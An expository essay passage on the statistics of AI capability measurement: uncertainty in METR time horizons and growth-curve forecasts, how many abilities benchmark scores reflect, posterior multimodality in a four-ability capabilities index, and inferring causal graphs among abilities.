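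The interval is so wide because a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. About 15% of the tasks are public, so an AI system might have seen them in training. When METR removed those tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is more than it changed under any other curve. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If so, a few tasks that happen to suit Opus 4.6 add nearly five hours to its horizon.

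Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than their recorded lengths, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. METR added artificial noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to what they would be without noise. This correction lowers the average of the four curves from 10.7 hours to 7.3 (last column of the table), and the curves then differ by a factor of only 1.15. METR regards the correction as very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

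All four curves were originally fitted as if the task lengths were exact, so they shared an error that averaging would not have removed. Close agreement between curves can result from a shared error like this.

Another error, in the opposite direction, arises because METR's task lengths leave out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for those attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Given possible errors of this size, the choice between a horizon of 8 hours and one of 12 is minor.

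### The two meanings of 80% success

The 80% horizon depends more on the model's structure. METR's curve depends only on a task's length, but tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI systems. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss added a random component to each task's difficulty to capture this. The component is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as an ordinary task 4.7 times as long.

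Moss distinguishes the typical horizon, the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, from the marginal horizon, the length at which it has that chance on a task picked at random. The two are equal at 50% success, but at 80% the marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of 0.8 minutes. METR had reported about 15 minutes.

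The marginal horizon is more useful to someone who wants to know how often an AI system will succeed in practice. A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss on this, but his or her own Bayesian model gave marginal horizons for recent systems that were about twice METR's published values. Moss's original analysis gave a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes for the newest system it covered, an eighth of METR's 42. The two models seem to differ by a factor of around 16 on the same quantity, compared with a factor of 2 among METR's success curves.

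The statistician suspected that Moss had counted errors in the expert estimates of task length as real differences in difficulty. This is plausible, since only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have measured human times. Averaging the two models is hard to defend until someone has checked, because if one of them treats these errors as differences in difficulty, correcting that model is better than averaging.

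### Four growth curves and their forecasts

METR bases its forecast on a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates, which implies exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months. Moss instead estimated task difficulties, system abilities and the growth of ability together, and tried four growth curves. A linear rise in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic curve allows the growth to accelerate. The power-law curve can bend either way, though it accelerated when fitted to the data, and the saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

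The table shows when each curve reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years of human work. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures forecasts of automated coding.

| Growth curve | Mean date for 1 month (95% interval) | Mean date for 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
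| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss compared the fits by ELPD-LOO, the expected log predictive density estimated by leave-one-out cross-validation. This score adds up the log probabilities that a model gives to each observation when fitted to all the others. The four curves' scores differed by at most about 6 points, and Moss treats the curves as fitting equally well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data barely changed the prior for that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

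Gaps in ELPD-LOO don't convert directly into posterior weights, so this example weights the linear, quadratic and power-law curves equally. The mean date for the 125-year horizon is then December 2030, which isn't the mean for any single curve. If each curve's interval is about four standard deviations wide, the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of 17 months, compared with 7 months for the linear curve alone. Differences between the curves account for about 62% of the variance. For the one-month horizon, they account for 47%, and the standard deviation is about 6 months.

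Reporting only the linear curve would give a 95% interval that starts in June 2031, after the mean dates of both accelerating curves. Moss adds that even the intervals for the separate curves are too narrow, because they leave out the uncertainty in the human times.

Errors in present horizons affect these dates much less than the choice between the linear and quadratic curves, whose dates are 31 months apart. Under the linear curve, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so cutting all horizons by 35% would delay a crossing by less than three months, and an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift it by about five. The definition of success can matter more than these errors. Moving from the typical to the marginal horizon at 80% success delays the linear curve's dates by 20 months.

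ErnestScribbler concludes that the doubling time is robust because it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This supports the estimate of growth so far, at least for errors in the human times. However, a doubling time describes future growth only if that growth stays exponential, and the three other curves have no constant doubling time. The choice of tasks can also change the doubling time more than those variations did. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

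### Why an average date may not exist

Suppose the saturating curve joins the average, so that each curve has a weight of one quarter. If T is the date on which the horizon reaches 125 years, its mean is

E(T) = Σ_k w_k E(T | S_k)

Under the saturating curve, the crossing almost never happens, so T is almost always infinite. This makes the sum infinite too, however small the curve's weight, unless that weight is zero. The same problem arises with any structure that gives some chance of never crossing.

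One way around this is to average only the cases that do cross. The result is December 2030 again, the same date as without the saturating curve. A reader who saw only that date would not know that the event has a one-in-four chance of never happening.

The probability of crossing by a given date causes no such trouble. It lies between 0 and 1 under every curve, so it always has an average:

P(T ≤ t) = Σ_k w_k P(T ≤ t | S_k)

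The table below applies this formula to the 125-year horizon, using smooth distributions chosen to match Moss's means and intervals. It treats "almost never" as never.

| Forecast | Probability by the end of 2030 | Median date | Probability of never crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear only | Below 1% | Mid-2032 | 0% |
| Quadratic only | 87% | Late 2029 | 0% |
| Linear, quadratic and power-law | 55% | Autumn 2030 | 0% |
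| All four | 41% | Late 2031 | 25% |

The median can exist even when the mean does not, because it depends only on when the accumulated probability reaches one half. It still changes with the weight of the saturating curve. If that weight is 10% and the other curves share the rest equally, the median is early 2031. If the weight is 50% or more, there is no median. For the equal-weight average of all four curves, a fair report would include the median, a lower quantile such as the 25% point in early 2030, and the 25% chance of never crossing. The usual 95% interval would have no upper end.

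MAP selection avoids these complications, but it relies on a single row of the table. The fits suggest that, from the same data, one analyst could report a probability below 1% for 2030 and another 87%.

Present horizons can also be missing. Some of METR's formula-free curves don't have to fall steadily, and in its noise simulations one of them sometimes never crossed 50%, so METR gives no corrected 50% horizon for that curve.

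### Can older or newer data separate the growth curves?

Moss's main analysis used only the newer version of METR's data. A METR researcher objected that the older data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. The researcher expected the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law to do best over the whole period.

Moss then merged the two data sets and refitted all four curves. The largest gap in ELPD-LOO shrank from about 6 points to about 3, so adding the older data did not help distinguish the curves. The close scores are only weak evidence that all four describe the data well, because curves that miss the same feature can score about equally well. Here, the older systems introduce a visible kink in the trend, which a single smooth curve has trouble following.

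A line with a bend in it is an obvious fifth candidate. Moss thought, judging by eye, that a line with a break around the release of OpenAI's o1 would fit METR's original plot better, but didn't fit one because the computation takes so long. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, describes growth of about 3 times a year before 2024 and about 10 times a year since. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Such a slowdown would delay the crossing dates without setting a ceiling. This argument is based on how developers train AI systems, and such outside evidence is probably needed to choose between curves that fit the scores equally well.

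A single new release provides little evidence about the shape of growth. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached about five, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The two point estimates imply a doubling time of under two months, but their 95% intervals overlap from 5.3 to 20.4 hours, so the apparent acceleration could easily be noise.

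METR's newest results date from November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but AI systems do worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

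Continued exponential growth is evidence against a saturating curve with a ceiling just above the systems of late 2025, but not against one with a higher ceiling. It does not show whether growth is exponential or slightly faster, because the linear and accelerating curves agree closely over short periods. The difference between coding and judgment also raises the possibility that different kinds of task follow different growth curves. If they do, no single curve would be right for all of them.

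Moss's forecasts suggest when a clearer test between the linear and quadratic curves might come. A one-month horizon before March 2028 would be surprising under the linear curve, and the lack of one by the end of October 2028 would be surprising under the quadratic. Reaching it between those dates would be compatible with both. The test also requires tasks that take people about a month, and these are expensive to time. If METR has to rely on expert estimates for most of them, an error of a factor of two in their lengths would shift the apparent date of a one-month horizon by about four months under the linear curve. The two curves' mean dates for reaching that horizon are only ten months apart.

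## How many abilities do benchmark scores measure?

Published answers range from one to four abilities. The number matters because a single index can't show an AI system improving at coding while its judgment stays the same. It also affects what surpassing human experts means, since with four abilities AI would have to surpass them on each one separately.

### One general ability

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI system a single number. The index uses the formula of Ho and colleagues, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The main argument for a single number is that benchmarks tend to rank systems in a similar order. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

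*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reports one factor in the scores of 156 systems on ten benchmarks. That factor explained 75% of the variance and was the only one to pass parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that explain more variance than factors in random data of the same size.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with one component explaining 95% of the variance in ten systems' scores on cybersecurity tasks. But the analysis standardized the columns of a 23-by-10 table. If each column is a system, as the dimensions suggest, the 95% means that the systems scored low on the same tasks, which could be true whether they differ in one ability or several.

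A general factor can also result from progress over time. Suppose coding and math scores both rise over time but are otherwise unrelated. If the shared rise accounts for nine times as much variance as everything else in each score, the correlation between them is 0.9, even though the two scores are uncorrelated among systems released in the same month. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out this problem and splits the data into periods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight systems from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four systems from September 2024 onward, when systems specialized in reasoning arrived. The fall is consistent with abilities separating, but Krakauer acknowledges that four systems are too few to establish it.

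A system's size can have the same effect as its date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in standard analyses is largely a proxy for size, because bigger systems do better at most things. In Kearns's alternative model, size influences several abilities, which then influence the scores. This model fitted a large set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor models did, and it had no such dominant factor. So the number of abilities an analyst finds depends partly on whether they count the effect of size as part of ability. Counting it makes sense for tracking overall progress, but not for predicting whether training on code will improve math.

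### A smaller second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine the variation in benchmark scores that the general factor doesn't explain. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. The second was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard math. The paper calls it "Claudiness" because the five systems that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

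These results rely on filled-in data. Epoch AI replaced each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar systems. This could hide small dimensions, because other systems' scores don't reflect a system's unusual strengths.

Later data support part of the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering and worse at math than their general index predicts, though the math gap was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A dimension like this may reflect one developer's priorities and fade when those change.

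Epoch AI also asks why one dimension dominates. A single deep ability might underlie all the scores, or developers might work separately on many unrelated abilities and improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, so counting factors doesn't show how many abilities a developer has to work on, or which abilities affect which others.

### Three abilities or four

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 systems on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance. The fit was poor, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when 0.95 is a common standard, though a Bayesian analysis also gave three factors. Separating the factors was useful because systems trained to follow instructions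 did better on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on language modeling (−0.50), and a single score would have hidden some of this. But all 29 systems date from early 2023 or before, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) also used three factors, for 5,055 systems and 858 questions. They chose three because the factors remained stable and interpretable across random splits of the data. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried every number of factors from one to twelve on twelve benchmarks. They chose four because the AIC improved sharply up to three factors and leveled off after four.

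| Source | Data | Basis for the number | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 systems, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Epoch AI | Systems with at least 8 scores on recent benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1, plus a borderline second |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 systems, 27 tasks | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
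| Huang and Gu | 5,055 systems, 858 questions | Stability and interpretability | 3 |
| Cai and colleagues | 285 systems, 12 benchmarks | AIC | 4 |

An analyst can't average over the rows of this table, because posterior weights compare structures fitted to the same data and these studies used different systems, tests and periods. Even studies that find the same number of abilities may find different ones. TruthfulQA, the test of truthful answering, is grouped with reasoning in Burnell and colleagues' analysis and with instruction following in Cai and colleagues', and it is almost the only test on its factor in Huang and Gu's.

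### The four-ability extension of the ECI

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the one-ability scale, so that readers could compare AI systems with, for example, domain experts. But most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many AI systems are the other way round. No single ranking can fit both patterns. A September 2026 extension of the index therefore gives each test-taker, human or AI, four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark is

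c + (1 − c) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and c is the score that guessing would earn. The non-negative loadings, a₁ to a₄, set how much each ability counts on that benchmark. Observed scores vary around the expected score by an amount that depends on the benchmark.

Suppose a four-option multiple-choice test has a difficulty of 1 and loadings of 1.5 on science, 0.5 on agentic work and zero on all other abilities. A system with a science ability of 2 and an agentic ability of 0 has an expected score of 91%. A system with a science ability of 1 and an agentic ability of 3 has the same expected score, because in this model strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the computation did not converge.

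They named each ability based on the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it. Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2, and agentic capabilities cover long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The other two are scientific knowledge and reasoning, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests.

### Why abilities need aligning before averaging

Many sets of abilities and loadings give exactly the same scores under this kind of formula. Suppose two runs of a computation each find a coding ability and a math ability, but list them in opposite orders:

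| | System's abilities | Loadings of a coding test | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Run 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Average of the parameters | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

Both runs describe a strong coder with no special talent for math. With no difficulty or guessing term, both predict a coding score of 88%. Averaging their parameters gives a system equally good at coding and math, with a predicted coding score of 73%. This problem is called label switching, and it can happen with real results. The first factor in Burnell and colleagues' Bayesian analysis is reasoning, while the first in their other analysis is comprehension. TruthfulQA's loadings on these two factors are 1.00 and −0.15, but its loadings on the two analyses' reasoning factors are 1.00 and 1.03.

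Signs cause a similar problem, as do rotations. An ability of −2 with a loading of −1 gives the same result as 2 with 1, but averaging the two solutions gives zero for both the ability and the loading. Turning both axes by 45 degrees changes the abilities from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41) and the loadings from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), but the abilities times their loadings still sum to 2. Cai and colleagues show that if the loadings are unrestricted, any invertible mixing of the factors leaves the fit unchanged.

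Analysts commonly use two remedies. Cai and colleagues chose four anchor benchmarks, such as MATH for mathematical skill, and required each to depend on one ability, with a positive loading. The other remedy, Procrustes alignment, rotates one solution until it matches another as closely as possible.

Averaging predicted scores across runs does not require aligning the runs' abilities first. In the example, both runs predict 88% on the coding test, so the average is 88% regardless of how each run orders its abilities. Huang and Gu similarly note that rotations do not affect the prediction of missing scores.

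### The priors that make the runs agree

Nonnegative loadings rule out sign flips and many rotations, but the data for the four-ability extension leave many other solutions possible. Only 6% of the cells in the table contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Repeated runs without further assumptions produced two different sets of abilities.

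The researchers added two priors. The first requires a domain expert to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. The second mildly favors estimates in which each release in a family of AI systems improves on the last, by more if the gap between releases is longer. With the first prior alone, the runs still disagreed about the abilities, but with both, all ten runs found the same four.

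The table shows how each version compares with the final one on ELPD-LOO, the leave-one-out prediction score.

| Version | Difference from the final version (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| One ability | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Three abilities, both priors | −191 ± 14 |
| Four abilities, human ordering only | −109 ± 17 |
| Four abilities, neither prior | −107 ± 18 |

The advantage of four abilities over one is about 30 standard errors, but AI systems alone may not need four. The researchers' one-ability index normally excludes eight benchmarks that people find easy. The comparison included them, so some of the gain probably comes from separating people from AI systems. The human ordering alone didn't change the predictions, so the gain of 107 depends on the assumption about releases. The comparison also included no version with two or five abilities.

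Gaps this large leave little reason to average over these versions. ELPD-LOO isn't a marginal likelihood, but if the log marginal likelihoods differed by even a tenth as much, the final version would have nearly all the posterior weight. The uncertainty within the final version is more serious.

### Ten runs, two solutions

Each run is a random walk through possible parameter values that should visit them in proportion to their posterior probability. Runs with different starting points should end up exploring the same region, but here six runs settled in one region and four in another. The two solutions have the same four abilities and describe the scores equally well, but they give different estimates of people's abilities. In the solution from the four runs, the nine human groups average 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities, 1.58 higher on legacy QA and 0.71 higher on fluid intelligence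 than in the other solution. For comparison, the researchers generally used an AI system in their forecasts only if the standard deviation of its ability was below 0.33.

The headline results come from the six-run solution, and the other solution is in an appendix. Both share a formula and priors, so they are two regions of one posterior rather than two structures. But leaving one out has the same effect as MAP selection, because the reported intervals don't account for an alternative that fits equally well.

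Averaging would combine the two solutions according to their posterior weights. Suppose the six-run solution gives an 80% probability that the best AI systems have passed the average person on fluid intelligence, and the four-run solution gives 20%. These figures are invented, but the researchers describe the claim as likely under the first solution and false under the second. The averaged probability is 56% if the six-run solution has a weight of 60%, 74% if its weight is 90%, and 26% if its weight is 10%.

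Reporting both positions with their weights would be clearer and more useful than averaging them. If one solution places a human group 2.71 units lower than the other does, and the lower solution has a weight of 40% and the higher one 60%, the group's average position is 1.08 units below the higher one, where neither solution places it.

### Why six runs out of ten is not a weight of 60%

The number of runs that reach a solution depends on where they start and how easily they can move. Suppose one region holds 90% of the posterior probability and another holds 10%, and no run can cross the gap between them. If half the runs start near each region, about half will end in each. Adding runs would bring the share in each region closer to half, not to 90% and 10%.

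Even if each run did pick a region in proportion to its weight, ten runs would be too few to estimate the weights precisely. Six out of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88% for the true share.

Two regions of parameter space that fit equally well can have different weights, because a region's weight depends on how much space it covers as well as on how probable its best values are. If two regions have equally high peaks, but one is 10% wider in each of 100 directions, the wider one holds about 14,000 times as much probability. The four-ability model has hundreds of parameters, so differences in width could easily matter more than small differences in fit. Choosing the run with the highest likelihood, as Cai and colleagues do, ignores width.

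The researchers could estimate the weights by computing the marginal likelihood of each region separately. They could also use tempering, which temporarily flattens the posterior so that runs can cross between regions. Or they could stack the runs, though this gives weights based on predictive performance instead of posterior probability.

### Conclusions that hold under both solutions

A conclusion that has a high probability under both solutions also has a high averaged probability, whatever the weights, because the average always lies between the two.

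| Question | Six-run solution | Four-run solution |
|---|---|---|
| Have the best AI systems passed every human group on science? | Yes, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95 | Yes; the human groups barely move |
| Have they passed the average person on fluid intelligence? | Probably | No |
| When will they pass every human group on agentic capabilities? | Around mid-2027 | Sooner |

Both solutions also give the same estimated abilities for the leading AI systems. Among AI systems, they differ only in the estimated agentic capabilities of 18 older or smaller ones. Comparisons among the leading systems are therefore safer than comparisons between them and people.

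However, both solutions use the same scores, and the science result partly reflects how much these tests reward broad recall. On WMDP Chemistry, people with PhDs in the field scored 43% and the best AI system scored 81%, but this is weak evidence about who would do better research. People also lead on legacy QA in both solutions, but no leading AI system has taken the tests that best define that ability, so the researchers rightly leave it out of their forecasts.

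The disagreement about agentic capabilities should be easier to resolve. The data include no human scores on SWE-Bench Pro or the two other benchmarks that best define this ability, so the estimate of human agentic ability depends on a few other measurements and the ordering prior. Suppose skilled generalists took a test that loads 1 on agentic ability and 0 on the others, with no credit for guessing. If the six-run solution predicted a score of 80%, and the group's agentic ability were 2.71 units lower in the four-run solution, the four-run solution would predict 21%. Testing even a small group of volunteers could show which prediction was closer.

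## Can a single causal graph of AI abilities be trusted?

A single graph fitted to benchmark scores can suggest which experiments to run, but the evidence so far doesn't justify relying on its arrows. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) inferred a graph of three abilities from a public leaderboard. One ability changed meaning when they added more data, and a training experiment supported the most stable arrow for some AI systems but not for others. Averaging over graphs shows how uncertain each arrow is, but it can't determine an arrow's direction when the scores fit both directions equally well.

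### What an arrow means

A directed acyclic graph is a set of points joined by arrows, in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. If the points are abilities, an arrow from instruction following to mathematics means that improving an AI system's instruction following would change its mathematical ability, even if every other ability in the graph were held fixed. A correlation between the two means only that systems good at one tend to be good at the other.

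In a linear graph, each ability is a weighted sum of the abilities that point to it, plus a random influence of its own. For systems built on Llama-3-8B, Jin and colleagues estimated:

instructions = 2.76 × reasoning + 24 × e₁

mathematics = 0.06 × reasoning + 0.27 × instructions + 4.1 × e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are random influences with a standard deviation of 1. If the arrows are right, raising reasoning by one unit raises mathematics by 0.06 directly and by 2.76 × 0.27, or about 0.75, through instruction following. A developer who wanted to improve these systems' mathematics would then have good reason to train them to follow instructions.

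### From a leaderboard to a graph

The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lists the results of 4,576 AI systems on six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a system follows explicit instructions about its answers, such as what format to use. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MMLU-Pro cover reasoning and knowledge in many subjects, and MATH Level 5 contains hard mathematics problems. GPQA is the science benchmark, and MuSR tests multi-step reasoning.

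Most systems on the leaderboard are fine-tuned, meaning that someone trained an existing base system further on chosen data. A strong base system raises all six scores, so the scores would be correlated even if no ability affected any other. To remove this effect, Jin and colleagues separately analyzed the systems built on each base system.

The researchers first checked whether the groups were alike. In five of the eight largest groups, the scores varied along nearly the same three directions, but the descendants of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B followed other patterns. They then also dropped the Qwen2-7B group because a shared graph fitted better without it. This left the descendants of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

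The resulting graph runs from general reasoning to instruction following to mathematics, with another arrow directly from reasoning to mathematics. The factor names are approximate. The reasoning factor depends mostly on BBH and MMLU-Pro, and the mathematics factor is almost identical to the MATH score. In the instruction factor, IFEval has a weight of 0.93 and MATH has a weight of 0.77. If two systems have equal IFEval scores, the one with the higher MATH score counts as better at "instruction following", which makes the arrow from instruction following to mathematics harder to interpret.

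### How the algorithm chooses an order

The algorithm first runs independent component analysis within each group to find three weighted sums of the scores that are statistically independent of one another. These sums should correspond to the random influences on the three abilities. This step works only if the influences don't follow a bell curve, and it returns the sums in no particular order.

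If the same abilities underlie every group, the weights in these sums have a common form:

W_k = B_k H

W_k holds the weights for group k. H turns benchmark scores into abilities and is the same for all groups. B_k describes the arrows in group k and is triangular because an ability can depend only on abilities earlier in the order. In every group, the first row of W_k should therefore be a multiple of the first row of H, the second row a mixture of the first two rows of H, and the third a mixture of all three.

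The algorithm uses this pattern to recover H one row at a time. It takes the first row from each group and finds the direction that fits them best. It then removes that direction from the second rows, finds the direction that best fits what remains, and does the same for the third rows.

Because the order of the rows is unknown, the algorithm does this for every possible arrangement. Three rows have six orders, so four groups have 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. The algorithm measures how much the supposedly independent influences mix in each combination and keeps the one with the least mixing. That combination scored 0.04, meaning that in the worst-fitting group, an average of 4% of the variance of each ability's own influence came from the influences on other abilities.

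Sizable correlations can remain even when the mixing score is small. In the published fit for Llama-3-8B, the mixing score was only 0.033, but the influences on instruction following and mathematics had a correlation of about 0.39.

The paper doesn't give the scores of the other 1,295 combinations, so readers can't tell how close they came to the best score. Even a full list of scores would not provide posterior weights, because the mixing score isn't a likelihood. To average over the orders, an analyst would need a probability model for the data.

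The search also considers only six of the 25 possible directed acyclic graphs of three abilities. The algorithm assumes that every pair is connected, so only the order of the abilities can vary. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive, since two abilities might be correlated without either affecting the other.

### Six base systems instead of four

Jin and colleagues tested the graph by adding two smaller groups of systems, the 65 descendants of Qwen2.5-3B and the 94 descendants of Llama-3.2-3B. The first factor, which had represented general reasoning, then became a trade-off between general reasoning and specialized skills.

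The researchers traced this change to two of the independent sums in these groups, one resembling general reasoning and the other resembling the trade-off. The algorithm could use either as the first factor with comparable error, and the researchers found it hard to argue that one made more sense. Reporting only the best-fitting graph doesn't show readers that there was an alternative with comparable error.

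The link from instruction following to mathematics remained, and the researchers call it stable, but its weight varied. Further doubt comes from a check in which they removed systems that scored lower on average than their own base system and refitted the graph to the original four groups.

| Base system | Link weight, four groups | Link weight, six groups | Link weight, four groups without poor fine-tunes |
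|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

Jin and colleagues say the overall pattern is unchanged after filtering, but the Llama and Qwen weights now have opposite signs. The filter may explain this. A system with a poor IFEval score can pass only if it does well on other benchmarks, so selecting on the average score creates a negative association between abilities. The fit was also worse, with a mixing score of up to 0.13. The reversal shows that the arrow depends on which systems the analyst includes, but given these problems it doesn't show that the original arrow was wrong.

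The method produces different graphs from different data. On an older version of the leaderboard, with different benchmarks, the first factor was truthfulness, followed by general reasoning and then mathematics. When Jin and colleagues applied the method to three mathematics tests, college mathematics came before the elementary and high-school levels, an order they call counterintuitive.

### Testing an arrow by fine-tuning

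If better instruction following causes better mathematics, training a system to follow instructions should raise its MATH score. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base systems on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. The last column below shows each IFEval gain multiplied by the weight of the arrow from instruction following to mathematics in the original graph. This assumes that one IFEval point is roughly one unit of the instruction factor.

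| Base system | IFEval, before and after | MATH, before and after | MATH gain implied by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | About 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | About 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | About 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | Not in the graph |

MATH scores rose for the two Qwen systems, by at most half the implied amount, and did not rise for the others. The researchers take this as support for the arrow, noting that the graph also gives Qwen the larger weights. The weights do correctly put Qwen ahead, but a weight of 0.27 for Llama-3-8B is hard to reconcile with no gain.

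The experiment doesn't rule out the arrow either. Training on IFEval's own prompts could raise the IFEval score without much improving general instruction following, so a small effect on mathematics would be unsurprising. The results table also has no error bars, so a 3-point change might be partly noise.

### The probability of an arrow

Bayesian model averaging doesn't require choosing one graph. Friedman and Koller (2000), in *Being Bayesian about Network Structure*, define the probability of an arrow as the total posterior weight of the graphs that contain it:

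P(arrow | D) = Σ_G P(G | D) × f(G)

Here f(G) is 1 if graph G contains the arrow and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an analyst can measure reasoning, instruction following and mathematics directly, gives every graph the same prior probability, and obtains these invented weights:

| Graph | Posterior weight |
|---|---|
| Reasoning → instructions → mathematics | 30% |
| Reasoning ← instructions → mathematics | 30% |
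| Reasoning ← instructions ← mathematics | 30% |
| The six graphs that connect all three pairs | 10% in total |

Instruction following and mathematics are connected in every graph, so the probability that they are connected is 100%. The arrow from instructions to mathematics appears in the first two graphs and in half of the fully connected ones, so its probability is 30 + 30 + 5 = 65%. The arrow from reasoning to instructions has a probability of 35%. With MAP selection, the analyst would have to pick one of three tied graphs and would then report each of its arrows as certain.

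An analyst couldn't average the arrows from Jin and colleagues' first factor in this way, because that factor represents general reasoning in one solution and a trade-off in another. It would be safer to average the change in the MATH score after a given kind of fine-tuning.

### Lists, thresholds and random walks

With three abilities, an analyst can score all 25 graphs. This soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows, for instance if the graph includes every benchmark or dozens of narrow skills. Five variables allow about 29,000 graphs. Twenty-one variables allow about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe (Kuipers, Suter and Moffa, 2018, *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks*).

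One solution is to average over the k best graphs. Tian and colleagues find them by building up from small sets of variables. Every directed acyclic graph has at least one variable with no outgoing arrows, so each of the best graphs for a set of variables combines a high-scoring choice of causes for such a variable with a high-scoring graph for the others.

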